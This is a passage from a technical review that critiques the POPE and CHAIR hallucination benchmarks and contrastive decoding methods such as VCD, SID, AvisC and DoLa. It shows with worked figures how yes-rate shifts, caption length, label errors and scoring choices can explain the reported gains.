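| MSCOCO, random | SID | 87.9 | 42.3 | 80.2 | 4.4 |
| GQA, adversarial | Plain | 80.9 | 54.0 | 84.9 | 23.1 |
| GQA, adversarial | VCD | 78.0 | 63.3 | 91.3 | 35.3 |
| GQA, adversarial | SID | 79.9 | 57.8 | 87.7 | 27.9 |

On the 3,000 random MSCOCO questions, VCD made the model say yes to about 130 more objects that were present and about 85 more that were absent. Accuracy rose by 1.5 points even though the model hallucinated nearly four times as often. On GQA, VCD added about 95 correct yes answers and 185 false ones, so a similar shift towards yes lowered accuracy by 2.9 points.

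The three POPE versions for each image collection use the same questions about present objects. The absent objects in the adversarial version produce more near-ties between yes and no, so a push towards yes causes more errors there. VCD's effect on MSCOCO accuracy accordingly fell from +1.5 points on the random version to +0.4 on the popular version and −1.7 on the adversarial version. The average gain across the three was under 0.1 points.

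Yin and colleagues tested the 7B and 13B models of LLaVA-1.5 on all three question sets for both A-OKVQA and GQA. VCD lowered accuracy in all 12 settings, and SID lowered it in 11 and left it unchanged in one. This happened even where the plain model answered yes too rarely. On GQA's random questions, SID moved the 7B model's yes rate from 45.5% to 49.1%, close to an even split, yet accuracy fell from 89.4% to 88.8%. Moving the yes rate towards balance therefore raises accuracy only if most of the answers that change were wrong.

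On the adversarial MSCOCO questions, Huo and colleagues reported a 4.0-point gain for SID with greedy decoding, whereas Yin and colleagues found a 1.3-point loss. The plain model's scores also differ, so the two groups evidently set up the test differently. The cause of the gain remains unclear without yes rates for Huo and colleagues' runs.

### Why the weakened pass leans towards no

VCD is based on the expectation that a noisy image makes the model fall back on what usually appears in such scenes, which on POPE should mean more false yes answers. Yin and colleagues tested the noisy image on its own, without the contrastive step, and found the reverse. With noise, LLaVA-1.5-7B answered yes to only 28.2% of the random MSCOCO questions, and its accuracy was 76.7%. These figures imply that it confirmed 55% of the present objects, compared with 76% without noise, while its false-positive rate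 fell slightly, from 2.1% to 1.5%.

They suggest that noise hides parts of the picture and the model answers no because it cannot see the object. They illustrate this with a question about the number of uncut fruits in a photograph. The model wrongly answered four with the clean image, then three, two and none as the noise increased. VCD still answered four, because the weakened pass had not reproduced the error that the subtraction was supposed to remove.

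If noise lowers the margin of "yes" over "no", subtracting the weakened pass raises that margin. This helps when the noise has hidden a real object. But noise can also remove the vague evidence that led the model towards "yes" for an absent object, and the subtraction then strengthens a hallucination.

SID's weakened pass also leaned towards no, answering yes to 43.1% of the adversarial GQA questions, compared with 54.0% for the plain model. The paper's MSCOCO figures for this pass, 79.0% accuracy and a 23.6% yes rate, cannot both be right. A model that answers yes to 23.6% of a balanced test gets at least 26.4% of the questions wrong, so its accuracy cannot exceed 73.6%.

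Subtracting other weakened passes can shift answers towards no. In *Energy-Guided Decoding for Object Hallucination Mitigation*, Liu, Deng and Zach (2025) found that models given no image had a high yes rate on GQA, so subtracting such a pass should favour no. In Bendre and colleagues' test with greedy decoding, ICD lowered the yes rate from 41.3% to 40.0%.

Adding noise does not always shift answers towards "yes". In *Token-Set Choice Confounds POPE*, Jayakumar and Thilak (2026) tested a variant of VCD that adds noise to the model's internal representation of the image and decides from the difference between the passes with and without noise. On the adversarial questions, it lowered LLaVA-1.5-7B's true-positive rate from 78.3% to 74.4% and its false-positive rate from 12.1% to about 8.2%. As a control, they also suppressed "yes" by a fixed amount on every question, which gave rates of 72.5%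 and about 6.1%. Accuracy was close to 83% with either method and with neither. The fixed suppression changes only the threshold, yet it raised d′ from 1.95 to 2.14, which is another reason not to read much into small changes in d′.

### Two sham methods

If the gains come from extra yes answers, a method that simply makes the model answer yes more often should do as well. Yin and colleagues built two such methods. Prompt-based adjustment adds the sentence "Answer Yes if possible" to the question. Output layer modification changes the answer to yes whenever the probabilities of "yes" and "no" differ by less than a threshold τ. Neither method detects hallucinations. The table gives the change in accuracy relative to plain greedy decoding on MSCOCO images.

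| Model and POPE version | Plain greedy | VCD | SID | Prompt asking for yes | Near-ties become yes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, random | 87.1 | +1.5 | +0.8 | +0.5 | +2.5 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, popular | 85.8 | +0.4 | −0.7 | +0.4 | +1.5 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, adversarial | 83.6 | −1.7 | −1.3 | +0.1 | 0.0 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B, random | 86.7 | +2.5 | +0.5 | +3.5 | +3.3 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B, popular | 86.0 | +1.3 | −0.9 | +2.4 | +2.6 |
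| LLaVA-1.5-13B, adversarial | 84.3 | −0.5 | −1.4 | +0.2 | −0.4 |
| Qwen-VL-Chat-7B, random | 85.9 | +1.8 | +0.6 | +1.4 | +2.3 |
| Qwen-VL-Chat-7B, popular | 85.6 | +1.5 | −0.3 | +1.2 | +1.8 |
| Qwen-VL-Chat-7B, adversarial | 84.0 | +0.5 | −0.8 | +0.1 | +0.8 |

The near-tie rule beat VCD in all nine rows, though in one row by only 0.1 points. The prompt beat SID in eight of the nine rows and did about as well as VCD overall, with four wins, four losses and a tie.

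The near-tie rule amounts to a threshold shift. Its only effect is to turn a "no" into a "yes" when "no" leads by less than τ. If "yes" and "no" share all the probability, this is the same as adding ln((1 + τ)/(1 − τ)) to the margin of every question. At τ = 0.4, for example, this adds 0.85, and every question on which "yes" has at least a 30% probability is answered "yes".

On the other two image collections, where the plain models were closer to balance between yes and no answers, the rule lowered accuracy. LLaVA-1.5-13B lost 6.3 points on the adversarial GQA questions with the rule, compared with 1.0 with VCD. The rule's success on MSCOCO therefore shows how easy it is to gain accuracy there, and is not a reason to use the rule.

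F1 favours yes answers, so it can hide the harm done by a shift towards yes. On GQA's random questions, the near-tie rule left the 7B model's accuracy unchanged at 89.4% but raised its F1 from 88.9% to 89.7%.

The sham methods show that a gain on POPE does not prove better recognition. A contrastive method with a similar gain may still work differently, since two methods can reach the same accuracy by changing different answers. Establishing whether they work the same way requires comparing their answers to individual questions.

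### Does the shift separate true from false yes answers?

Bendre and colleagues ran LLaVA-1.5-7B on the 9,000 MSCOCO questions, with greedy decoding and α = 1. The plain model correctly answered yes for 3,453 of the 4,500 present objects and wrongly answered yes for about 260 of the 4,500 absent ones. For each of these yes answers, they computed how far the contrast moved the margin of "yes" over "no".

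A selective method should push false yes answers towards no and leave correct yes answers alone. The selectivity score is the probability that a randomly chosen false yes is pushed away from yes more strongly than a randomly chosen correct yes, so a score of 0.5 is chance level.

| Method | Selectivity | Mean shift, false yes | Mean shift, correct yes | Accuracy | Accuracy if every question gets the mean shift |
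|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCD | 0.523 | +3.32 | +3.60 | 85.04% | 86.48% |
| ICD | 0.639 | −0.17 | −0.06 | 85.04% | 84.93% |
| SID | 0.691 | +1.61 | +3.11 | 85.89% | 86.43% |

VCD's score was indistinguishable from chance, and it pushed 96.5% of the false yes answers further towards yes. SID and ICD did better than chance, but SID still pushed 79.7% of the false yes answers further towards yes, though less strongly than it pushed the correct ones. ICD shifted answers in the right direction, but by too little to overturn many of them.

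VCD's near-chance result came from a test sensitive enough to detect a selective shift. Bendre and colleagues built an artificial shift from a classifier trained to detect, from the model's internal state, whether the object was present, and this shift scored 0.885. They also found that the test would have detected a selective component of 0.15 added to VCD's shift, which is about a twenty-fourth of that shift's average size.

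They dismiss the scores of ICD and SID partly because hallucination explains less than 3% of the variation in either method's shift. But only 7% of the yes answers were hallucinations, and with groups this uneven, a selectivity of 0.69 corresponds to roughly 3% of the variation if the shifts are normally distributed. The small percentage therefore adds no information beyond the score.

The model does contain the information needed for a better correction. A classifier could detect whether the object was present from the model's state at layer 8 of 32, and could identify hallucinations by layer 12. Bendre and colleagues then applied the model's output step to every layer to see where VCD's two passes diverge. On the false yes answers, the shift averaged only 0.19 over the first 12 layers, peaked at 17.88 in layer 19 and shrank to 3.32 at the output. They acknowledge that a late shift could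 still be informed, so the evidence that VCD's shift is uninformed comes from the selectivity scores rather than the layer at which the shift appears.

### A single constant, and a fairer test

Bendre and colleagues also replaced the contrast with a single constant for all 9,000 questions. The best constant, 0.84, reached 86.86% accuracy, compared with 85.49% for plain greedy decoding and 85.89% for SID, the best contrastive method. Yin and colleagues' near-tie rule averages 86.83% over the same three versions of POPE, as we would expect if the two controls do the same thing.

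The constant had an advantage, because the researchers chose it on the same questions they scored it on. This probably inflates the result very little, since they fitted only one number to 9,000 questions. A more serious problem is that they did not tune the threshold of the contrastive methods. A contrastive method that separates present from absent objects well but shifts answers too far towards yes would look worse than it is.

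In the last column of the table, every question gets the method's own average shift, which avoids part of this problem. This raised accuracy by 1.4 points for VCD and 0.5 for SID, and lowered it by 0.1 for ICD. The question-by-question variation in VCD's shift therefore reduced accuracy on balance at its actual threshold.

Bendre and colleagues conclude that the contrast is a "uniform translation of the margin", but this is inconsistent with their own figures. VCD's shift averaged about +3.6 on the questions the model answered yes to and +1.23 over all questions, so it must have averaged about −0.4 on the questions the model answered no to. For SID, the averages for yes and no answers are +3.0 and −1.0. The contrast evidently widened many margins in both directions, as sharpening does, as well as pushing near-ties towards yes.

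Measuring selectivity by the shift alone can mislead in either direction. If a contrast doubles every margin, a false yes with a margin of 1 shifts by 1, and a correct yes with a margin of 3 shifts by 3. The shifts separate the two perfectly, even though the contrast has added no information and changes no answer.

A contrast can also make false and correct yes answers easier to separate when its selectivity is at chance. Suppose two false yes answers have margins of 1 and 5, and two correct ones have margins of 3 and 7. No threshold separates the two groups. In each group, the contrast then raises the smaller margin by 1 and lowers the larger by 3. Selectivity is at chance because the shifts are the same in both groups. Yet both false answers now have a margin of 2 and both correct ones a margin of 4, so a threshold of 3 separates them perfectly.

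The fairer test is therefore to compare how well the final and original margins separate present from absent objects. It should cover all 9,000 questions, because the yes answers alone leave out the 1,047 present objects that the model missed, which make up about 80% of its errors. Bendre and colleagues did not report such a score, which does not depend on any threshold, though they could have calculated it from the margins they already had.

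The available figures suggest that VCD would not do well on it. In the same tests, the near-tie rule had a lower average yes rate than VCD (46.9% against 49.4%) but was 1.3 points more accurate. SID's result is harder to predict, because its shift does carry some information.

### AvisC and the two rates

Chen and colleagues report both rates for four contrastive methods on the same 9,000 questions with LLaVA-1.5-7B. These runs used sampling, so the results are not directly comparable with those from greedy decoding.

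| Method | True-positive rate | False-positive rate | Yes rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No contrast | 74.36 | 8.11 | 41.23 | 83.12 |
| VCD | 76.64 | 10.36 | 43.50 | 83.14 |
| ICD | 72.91 | 7.02 | 39.97 | 82.94 |
| SID | 78.31 | 8.91 | 43.61 | 84.70 |
| AvisC | 76.02 | 7.04 | 41.53 | 84.49 |

AvisC is the only method that confirmed more present objects than the plain model (about 75 more) and also affirmed fewer absent ones (about 48 fewer). Its yes rate barely changed. SID was more accurate than AvisC but produced more false positives than the plain model. Ranking by accuracy alone therefore puts SID first, even though it hallucinates more than AvisC.

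This result is a counterexample to the claim that every contrastive gain on POPE comes from extra yes answers. Chen and colleagues go further and call it "genuine hallucination suppression", but that does not follow under sampling, because sharpening alone can improve both rates. In Bendre and colleagues' study, the plain model with greedy decoding had a true-positive rate of 76.7% and a false-positive rate of 5.7%, both better than AvisC's. The set-ups may differ in other ways, but showing that AvisC does more than reduce sampling noise would require running it with greedy decoding.

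### Reading off the answer, and wrong labels

The evaluation script can also shift the yes rate. LLaVA's vocabulary has separate tokens for "yes" and "Yes", with and without a leading space. Jayakumar and Thilak found that LLaVA-1.5-7B, under greedy decoding, always generated the capitalised forms with a leading space. A script that compared the logits of lower-case "yes" and "no" without the space gave a yes rate of 76.0% on the adversarial questions, although the model had answered yes to 45.2% of them. It also gave an F1 of 76.1% instead of 82.2%.

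The two scores come from identical model outputs, but they differ by more than the adversarial gains in five of the six papers Jayakumar and Thilak surveyed. None of the six states how it extracted the answers, so we don't know whether any of them made this mistake. Using the same faulty script for the baseline and the method could still distort a paper's gain, because the script misreads only the "no" answers.

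The labels are another source of error. *Interpreting and Mitigating Hallucination in MLLMs through Multi-agent Debate* (2024) corrected some of them, such as a plate labelled as a bowl, and removed ambiguous questions. Neuhaus and Hein (2025), in *RePOPE*, then had two people relabel all 500 MSCOCO images. Of the questions labelled yes, 9.3% had the wrong label and 13.8% were ambiguous, compared with 1.7% and 4.3% of those labelled no.

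This imbalance rewards a shift towards yes. When a scooter is wrongly labelled a motorcycle, a model that correctly answers no loses a point, and a method that makes it answer yes gains the point by introducing an error. About 140 of the 3,000 questions in each version are mislabelled in this way, while VCD's net gain on the random version was 45 questions.

Once the wrong labels are corrected and the ambiguous questions are removed, the right answer is yes for about 43% of the remaining questions, so the usual target of a 50% yes rate is too high. Liu and colleagues treat 50% as optimal and use distance from it as a measure of their decoding method's success. But part of the apparent bias towards no on MSCOCO may come from correct answers to mislabelled questions.

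Neuhaus and Hein compared models rather than decoding methods, and the models' rankings changed considerably. InternVL2.5-26B, with a yes rate of 54.0%, fell from first to tenth place by average F1, while Ovis2-4B, with 46.0%, rose from third to first. On the random version, most models' false positives nearly doubled, because many yes answers previously counted as correct were about objects that were not present.

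Newer models are also hard to tell apart by their POPE scores. In *To See or To Please* (2026), seven of nine models scored above 85%, and the top six had F1 scores within 3 points of each other. *DASH* (2025) re-examined the false positives that models current at the time still produced, and found that 22.6% of the images were ambiguous.

A gain of one or two points from a decoding method is smaller than the share of wrong labels, so correcting the labels could erase or reverse it. Researchers who saved their models' answers could check this without rerunning any model, by scoring the plain, VCD and SID answers against the RePOPE labels.

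## Caption benchmarks: length, wording and coverage

Reported CHAIR-S scores for plain LLaVA-1.5-7B appear to differ widely, even though a model using greedy decoding gives the same caption for a picture every time. Bendre and colleagues measured 50.0. *Segmentation-Based Attention Entropy* (Song, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reports 47.9, and Yin and colleagues report 21.6, probably for the same model. The largest gap, 28.4 points, is several times the effect of any contrastive method on CHAIR-S in the comparisons so far.

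### Which settings explain the gap

Bendre and colleagues used 500 images from the MSCOCO validation set, the prompt "Describe this image in detail." and a limit of 1,024 tokens. Song and colleagues used 1,000 images and a limit of 512 tokens, and did not report their prompt. The 2.1-point difference between their scores could easily be chance, since the standard error of a difference between samples of these sizes is about 2.7 points.

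The difference in token limits should hardly matter, because the model usually stops long before either one. Zhang and colleagues also allowed 512 tokens when they tested MESA, but the plain model's captions had an average length of only 98.7. The plain model's CHAIR-S was 48.8 on 1,000 images, with almost the same prompt that Bendre and colleagues used.

Yin and colleagues don't state the prompt, images or token limit behind their 21.6, but tests with a short token limit give similar scores. When Song and colleagues stopped captions at 64 tokens, greedy CHAIR-S fell to 21.3. Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Object Hallucination in LVLMs via Attention Imbalance Rectification*, measured 51.8 with a limit of 256 tokens and 20.8 with a limit of 64. The CHAIR-I scores follow the same pattern. Yin and colleagues report 7.2, which is close to the 6.6 and 6.2 measured at 64 tokens and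 well below the 13.6 and 13.7 measured at 256. A limit of about 64 tokens would explain nearly all of the gap, although a prompt asking for a brief caption could have the same effect.

This may also explain why SID lowered CHAIR-S under greedy decoding for Huo and colleagues but raised it for Yin and colleagues. Both results could be right if Yin and colleagues scored only the openings of captions and SID helps only in later sentences.

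### Why longer captions score worse

Song and colleagues varied the token limit for LLaVA-1.5-7B and also reported object F1, which combines recall (the share of annotated objects that the caption names) and precision (the share of named objects that are in the picture). The last row is their own method, which changes the model's attention to the image.

| Method | CHAIR-S, 64 tokens | CHAIR-S, 128 tokens | CHAIR-S, 256 tokens | F1, 64 tokens | F1, 256 tokens |
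|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-p sampling | 25.6 | 54.1 | 56.0 | 68.7 | 72.2 |
| Greedy decoding | 21.3 | 46.9 | 47.9 | 74.5 | 77.0 |
| Beam search | 18.7 | 50.2 | 52.1 | 73.3 | 76.8 |
| OPERA | 17.0 | 47.2 | 48.5 | 74.3 | 76.8 |
| VCD | 23.2 | 53.9 | 55.4 | 71.9 | 73.7 |
| Attention-entropy method | 16.4 | 21.7 | 24.2 | 73.7 | 76.6 |

Greedy decoding produces the same first 64 tokens whatever the limit. The rise from 21.3 to 47.9 therefore comes entirely from the roughly 266 captions, out of 1,000, whose first false object appears after token 64.

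CHAIR-S rises partly because longer captions mention more objects. If each of n object mentions is false with probability h, independently of the others, the chance of at least one false mention is 1 − (1 − h)ⁿ. With h = 6.6%, the CHAIR-I at 64 tokens, a CHAIR-S of 21.3% corresponds to about 3.5 mentions per caption. Doubling the number of mentions with the same h would raise CHAIR-S to 38%.

The measured value is higher. CHAIR-I also doubled, which would not happen if the extra mentions had the same error rate, so later mentions must be false more often than early ones. If the full caption contains twice as many mentions as its first 64 tokens, about a fifth of the later ones are false.

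The token limit can also change which method looks better. Beam search beat greedy decoding by 2.6 points at 64 tokens but lost by 4.2 at 256. OPERA went from 4.3 points ahead of greedy decoding to 0.6 behind. OPERA's reversal may not be general, since Sun and colleagues found it ahead of greedy decoding at both limits. VCD was worse than greedy decoding at both limits in both papers.

Setting a short length limit is an easy way to lower CHAIR. Greedy captions cut off at 64 tokens have a lower CHAIR-S than the full captions from the attention-entropy method (21.3 against 24.2), though their F1 is 2.5 points lower than that of full greedy captions. The cut-off does not detect hallucinations, and neither did the rule that turned near-ties into yes on POPE.

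### How the opening affects the rest

Captions of equal length can differ in how many objects they name. Chen and colleagues tested whether the wording of the opening affects this. They had LLaVA-1.5-7B use sampling to describe 500 images, and selected 120 descriptions whose first sentence contained no false object. They added "In addition," and one of two passages to each first sentence, and had the model continue as if it had written the passage.

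The neutral passage is a general statement that the description continues in an ordinary way. The descriptive passage describes the scene as "bright, colorful, clear, vivid, and richly detailed" and lists some colours. Neither passage mentions a new object. For each image, the researchers cut the longer continuation to the length of the shorter one and scored only the continuations.

| Opening | Object mentions | False mentions | CHAIR-I | Continuations with a false object | CHAIR-S |
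|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 135 | 32 | 23.70% | 24 of 120 | 20.00% |
| Descriptive | 195 | 47 | 24.10% | 38 of 120 | 31.67% |

The model named 44% more objects after the descriptive opening than after the neutral one, in the same number of tokens, and about the same share of the mentions were false. Of the 195 mentions after the descriptive opening, 47 were false, compared with 46 expected at the neutral opening's error rate. The opening changed how many objects the model named but not how reliably it recognised them. A decoding method that changes adjectives early in a caption can therefore raise or lower CHAIR-S later in the caption without correcting any object words.

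The size of the effect is uncertain. A difference of 14 continuations out of 120 is only just too large to put down to chance. The neutral passage also includes a statement that it avoids "specific details, or new visual information", which may have made the model less likely to name objects. There was no run without an added passage, so we can't tell whether the descriptive opening raised the number of mentions or the neutral one lowered it.

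Contrastive methods change the wording in this direction. On the same 500 images, Chen and colleagues counted adjectives, adverbs, numbers and expressions of position per 100 words. Captions from VCD, ICD, SID, AvisC and FuzzyCD all contained more of them than the plain model's captions. But close to half the words in the descriptive passage are adjectives or adverbs, far more than in ordinary text, so the experiment doesn't show how much a small increase matters.

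A second experiment used openings that the methods had generated. The plain model's continuations had a hallucination rate of 21.26% after its own openings, compared with 22.51% after VCD's, 22.45% after ICD's, 22.50% after SID's and 23.28% after AvisC's. Chen and colleagues use this to explain why AvisC, which had the best margins in their multiple-choice test, did not reduce hallucination in full descriptions on AMBER. In that benchmark, 48.0% of AvisC's descriptions contained a hallucination, compared with 46.4% for the plain model and 39.0% for SID.

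The explanation is probably incomplete. AvisC's openings raised the rate by only about 0.8 points more than SID's did, but the two methods differ by 9 points in full descriptions, although the two measures are not directly comparable.

### What CHAIR leaves out

Bendre and colleagues acknowledge that CHAIR misses false objects outside its 80 types and fixed list of synonyms, but argue that comparisons remain valid because every method is scored with the same metric. That argument holds only if the methods use similar words. If one method's caption mentions a nonexistent chair and another's mentions a nonexistent lectern, CHAIR counts only the chair as an error.

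Zhang and colleagues found that Nullu, a method that tries to remove hallucination-related directions from the model, made rare words more frequent and common words less so. Its CHAIR score could therefore be lower partly because CHAIR's word list misses some errors, though they did not test this.

CHAIR can also penalise correct details. Chen and colleagues point out that the MSCOCO annotations are incomplete and that annotators are more likely to miss small objects. A thorough caption is more likely to mention such objects, and CHAIR counts them as false if neither the annotations nor the human captions include them.

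The simplest way to avoid rewarding captions that omit objects is to report average caption length and object recall alongside CHAIR, with the same token limit for every method. AMBER has its own measure of coverage, the share of annotated objects that a description mentions. SID's coverage on AMBER was 52.2%, compared with 50.7% for the plain model, which suggests that it did not reduce hallucination by omitting more objects. However, both runs used sampling, so sharpening could still account for the improvement.

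F1 is less informative than recall and precision separately, because a gain in one can hide a loss in the other.

### Whether large reductions preserve coverage

F1 can stay nearly the same while recall falls, as it did with the attention-entropy method. This method uses a separate segmentation model to divide the picture into types of region, such as sofa or dog, and measures how widely each attention head spreads its attention over them. It then pushes the heads with the most scattered attention more strongly towards a pattern averaged over all heads. With LLaVA-1.5-7B, CHAIR-S fell from 47.9 under greedy decoding to 24.2. F1 only fell from 77.0 to 76.6, because a rise in precision from 75.8% to 87.3% largely offset a drop in recall from 78.1% to 68.2%.

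We can estimate how many objects the captions name for every 100 annotated ones from precision and recall. The number of true objects equals the recall, and the number of false ones is recall × (1/precision − 1).

| Model and decoding | True objects named | False objects named |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, greedy | 78.1 | 24.9 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, attention entropy | 68.2 | 9.9 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B, greedy | 77.6 | 21.0 |
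| LLaVA-1.5-13B, attention entropy | 64.8 | 10.6 |

With the 7B model, the method removed about 15 false objects and 10 true ones. With the 13B model, it removed more true objects (12.8) than false ones (10.4), and F1 fell from 78.2 to 73.9. The omissions were still selective, since false objects made up a much larger share of the removed objects than of those in the original captions. But cutting off the end of a caption would also be selective, because objects mentioned later are more likely to be false. Song and colleagues do not report caption length, so we can't tell how much of this effect came from shorter captions.

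The attention-entropy method has an advantage over simply cutting captions short. Its full captions score 2.1 points higher on F1 than greedy captions cut at 64 tokens, with similar CHAIR scores. When both methods were limited to 64 tokens, it also lowered CHAIR-S from 21.3 to 16.4.

This balance is sensitive to the strength of the intervention. At the default strength of 0.5, recall, the share of annotated objects that the captions named, was 68.2%. At 0.6, CHAIR-S fell to 2.6, but recall was only 37.8%. At 0.7, CHAIR-S was 1.4 and recall 8.9%. Song and colleagues warn that a strong intervention can lower CHAIR by suppressing objects altogether.

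The evidence on coverage is more favourable for attention imbalance rectification (AIR), the method of Sun and colleagues. AIR acts on the 20 attention heads that contribute most to hallucinated words. When one of these heads gives too much attention to text, AIR multiplies the head's attention to text by 0.1 and its attention to the image by 3.5. It also evens out attention across individual tokens.

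On LLaVA-1.5, AIR lowered CHAIR-S from 51.8 to 28.8 at 256 tokens and from 20.8 to 14.8 at 64. F1 rose from 0.83 to 0.86. The main results don't include recall or caption length, but recall may have stayed level. If precision here means 1 minus CHAIR-I, recall was about 80% for greedy decoding and 81% for AIR. That definition could also explain why the greedy F1 is higher than the 0.77 measured by Song and colleagues.

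AIR also raised the model's score on MM-Vet, a test of general skills with open-ended questions, from 27.6 to 32.0. AD-HH, an earlier method with a CHAIR-S of 35.2, lowered the MM-Vet score to 23.5. A method can therefore greatly reduce CHAIR while weakening general skills that a caption test does not measure.

### When a caption ends

Some interventions shorten captions directly. Zhang and colleagues studied VTI, which shifts the model's internal activations in a fixed direction. They fed the model the same text with and without VTI and measured, at each step, how far the end token's logit was below the highest logit of any other token. VTI reduced this gap at every step, which made the model more likely to stop. Stronger shifts produced shorter captions.

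Their caption tests report recall and length for all methods. VCD is the only one in this table that did not use greedy decoding.

| Model and method | CHAIR-S | Recall | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5, plain | 48.8 | 77.7 | 98.7 |
| LLaVA-1.5, VTI | 40.7 | 75.1 | 80.3 |
| LLaVA-1.5, Nullu | 44.8 | 75.1 | 97.8 |
| LLaVA-1.5, MESA | 31.0 | 75.8 | 93.5 |
| Qwen-VL, plain | 38.7 | 72.7 | 82.4 |
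| Qwen-VL, VCD | 37.6 | 64.9 | 71.3 |
| Qwen-VL, VTI | 31.4 | 72.3 | 70.1 |
| Qwen-VL, MESA | 29.0 | 72.7 | 83.7 |

VTI shortened LLaVA-1.5's captions by 19%, so part of its 8.1-point improvement probably comes from the shorter length. Cutting each caption generated without VTI to the length of the VTI caption for the same image would show how much. Recall fell by only 2.6 points, which suggests that the missing text named few objects that were in the image and not already mentioned.

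MESA's result on Qwen-VL is the clearest evidence here that hallucination can be reduced without making captions shorter or less complete. CHAIR-S fell by 9.7 points, while recall stayed the same and captions became slightly longer. On LLaVA-1.5, CHAIR-S fell by 17.8 points, but recall also fell by 1.9 points and captions became 5% shorter. Under five kinds of sampling, MESA shortened LLaVA-1.5's captions by 9 to 10% and lowered recall by 0.9 to 4.2 points, so it preserved coverage less well than under greedy decoding.

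VCD lowered CHAIR-S on Qwen-VL by 1.1 points, a small improvement on that metric, but its captions were also 13% shorter and recall was 7.8 points lower. Losing that much content could lower CHAIR-S by itself.

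## Contrasting layers in text models: the DoLa results and their replication

A text model has no image to blur, so DoLa takes its weakened pass from one of the model's earlier layers. The model processes its input through a stack of layers (32 in LLaMA 7B) and normally converts only the last layer's output into a prediction. Chuang and colleagues expected facts to enter the prediction in the later layers. In their example about the capital of Washington State, "Seattle" is about equally likely at every layer because it is a plausible guess, while the correct answer, "Olympia", gains probability in the later layers.

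### How DoLa picks a token

At each step, DoLa does the following:

1. It applies the model's output step, which normally follows the last layer, to each candidate layer. This gives a full probability distribution for every candidate.
2. It compares each distribution with the last layer's and picks the layer that differs most.
3. It scores each token by the logarithm of its probability at the last layer divided by its probability at the picked layer.
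4. It removes the tokens that fail the plausibility constraint and applies a softmax to the remaining scores.

The measure of difference in step 2 is the Jensen–Shannon divergence. For two distributions P and Q with average M = (P + Q)/2, it is

JSD(P, Q) = ½ Σ P ln(P/M) + ½ Σ Q ln(Q/M)

It is 0 when the distributions are identical and ln 2, about 0.69, when they don't overlap.

Suppose the last layer gives "Seattle" 45% and "Olympia" 40%, the picked layer gives them 40% and 10%, and the constraint removes all other tokens. The log ratios are ln(45/40) = 0.12 for "Seattle" and ln(40/10) = 1.39 for "Olympia". After the softmax, "Olympia" has a probability of 78%. Unlike VCD, DoLa scores tokens by this ratio alone, so the last layer's ranking matters only through the constraint.

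The user has to choose the candidate layers. For LLaMA 7B, Chuang and colleagues compared the even-numbered layers of the lower half with those of the upper half on validation questions. The upper half did better on TruthfulQA and the lower half on FACTOR. In support of their account, they found that the layer whose predictions differed most from the last layer's was between 20 and 30 for 59% of tokens in names, but for only 22% of other tokens. The model's predictions of names evidently change in late layers, but this doesn't show that they become more accurate.

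Using a single fixed layer did slightly better than picking a new layer for each token on most TruthfulQA and FACTOR tests. On FACTOR's news passages, even randomly chosen layers raised LLaMA 7B's score from 58.3% to 60.0%, compared with 62.0% for DoLa, but they lowered the scores of the three larger models.

### The 2023 results

Chuang and colleagues tested the four original LLaMA models. Each cell gives the score without and with DoLa, in percent. The last two columns are for written answers to TruthfulQA questions, generated with greedy decoding and judged by a fine-tuned GPT-3 model.

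| Model | MC1 | MC2 | FACTOR, news | Truthful answers | Informative answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 25.6 → 32.2 | 40.6 → 63.8 | 58.3 → 62.0 | 30.4 → 42.1 | 96.3 → 98.3 |
| LLaMA 13B | 28.3 → 28.9 | 43.3 → 64.9 | 61.1 → 62.5 | 38.8 → 48.8 | 93.6 → 94.9 |
| LLaMA 33B | 31.7 → 30.5 | 49.5 → 62.3 | 63.8 → 65.4 | 62.5 → 56.4 | 69.0 → 92.4 |
| LLaMA 65B | 30.8 → 31.1 | 46.9 → 64.6 | 63.6 → 66.2 | 50.2 → 54.3 | 84.5 → 94.7 |

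MC2, the share of probability that goes to true answers, rose by 13 to 23 points. MC1 hardly moved except on the 7B model.

The results for written answers also need careful interpretation. With the 33B model, DoLa produced fewer truthful answers but raised the combined score for truthful and informative answers from 31.7% to 49.1%. The share of questions answered with "I have no comment", which the judge counts as truthful but uninformative, fell from 38% without DoLa to 8% with it. Some of the combined gain therefore came from the model answering more often.

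Outside the LLaMA family, DoLa raised MPT-7B's accuracy on the news passages from 67.4% to 68.5%. It lowered the accuracy of the much smaller GPT-2 Medium from 41.0% to 22.2%, which is worse than random guessing among the four options.

### The missing softmax

An evaluator normally scores a ready-made answer by adding up the log-probabilities of its tokens. A log-probability is never positive, so an extra token cannot raise the total. For TruthfulQA's multiple-choice tests, however, Chuang and colleagues left out the softmax in step 4 and added up the raw log ratios. They say in an appendix that they did this because it gave better results. On LLaMA 7B, MC2 was 63.8% without the softmax and 52.2% with it.

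Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025), in *Steering off Course*, traced the difference to answer length. A log ratio is positive whenever the last layer gives a token more probability than the picked layer does. If most of an answer's tokens have positive log ratios, a longer answer gets a higher total.

Suppose a short answer has two tokens and a long one has five. Each answer token has a log ratio of 1 and competes with one other token, whose log ratio is 0. The softmax then gives each answer token a probability of 73.1%.

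| | Short answer (2 tokens) | Long answer (5 tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of raw log ratios | 2 | 5 |
| Share of the total, without the softmax | 4.7% | 95.3% |
| Probability, with the softmax | 53.4% | 20.9% |
| Share of the total, with the softmax | 71.9% | 28.1% |

If the long answer is the true one, leaving out the softmax raises its contribution to MC2 from 28% to 95%. If we subtract 2 from every log ratio, so that the answer tokens have −1 and their competitors −2, the softmax gives the same probabilities as before. The raw sums become −2 and −5, and now the short answer gets 95.3%. Raw sums can therefore reward or punish length, depending on the signs. (Da Silva and colleagues write that the raw values are all positive. That can't hold for every token, because both distributions add up to 1, but it may hold for most tokens in plausible answers.)

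They built a sham method with no contrast between layers to show that the bias alone can produce the gain. It shifts the plain model's logits so that the lowest is 0, adds 20 to each logit, and sums the results without a softmax. They chose 20 because it gave the largest improvement. The table shows MC2 scores.

| Model | Plain | DoLa with softmax | DoLa without softmax | Sham method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
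| LLaMA 7B | 40.6 | 52.0 | 61.8 | 61.5 |
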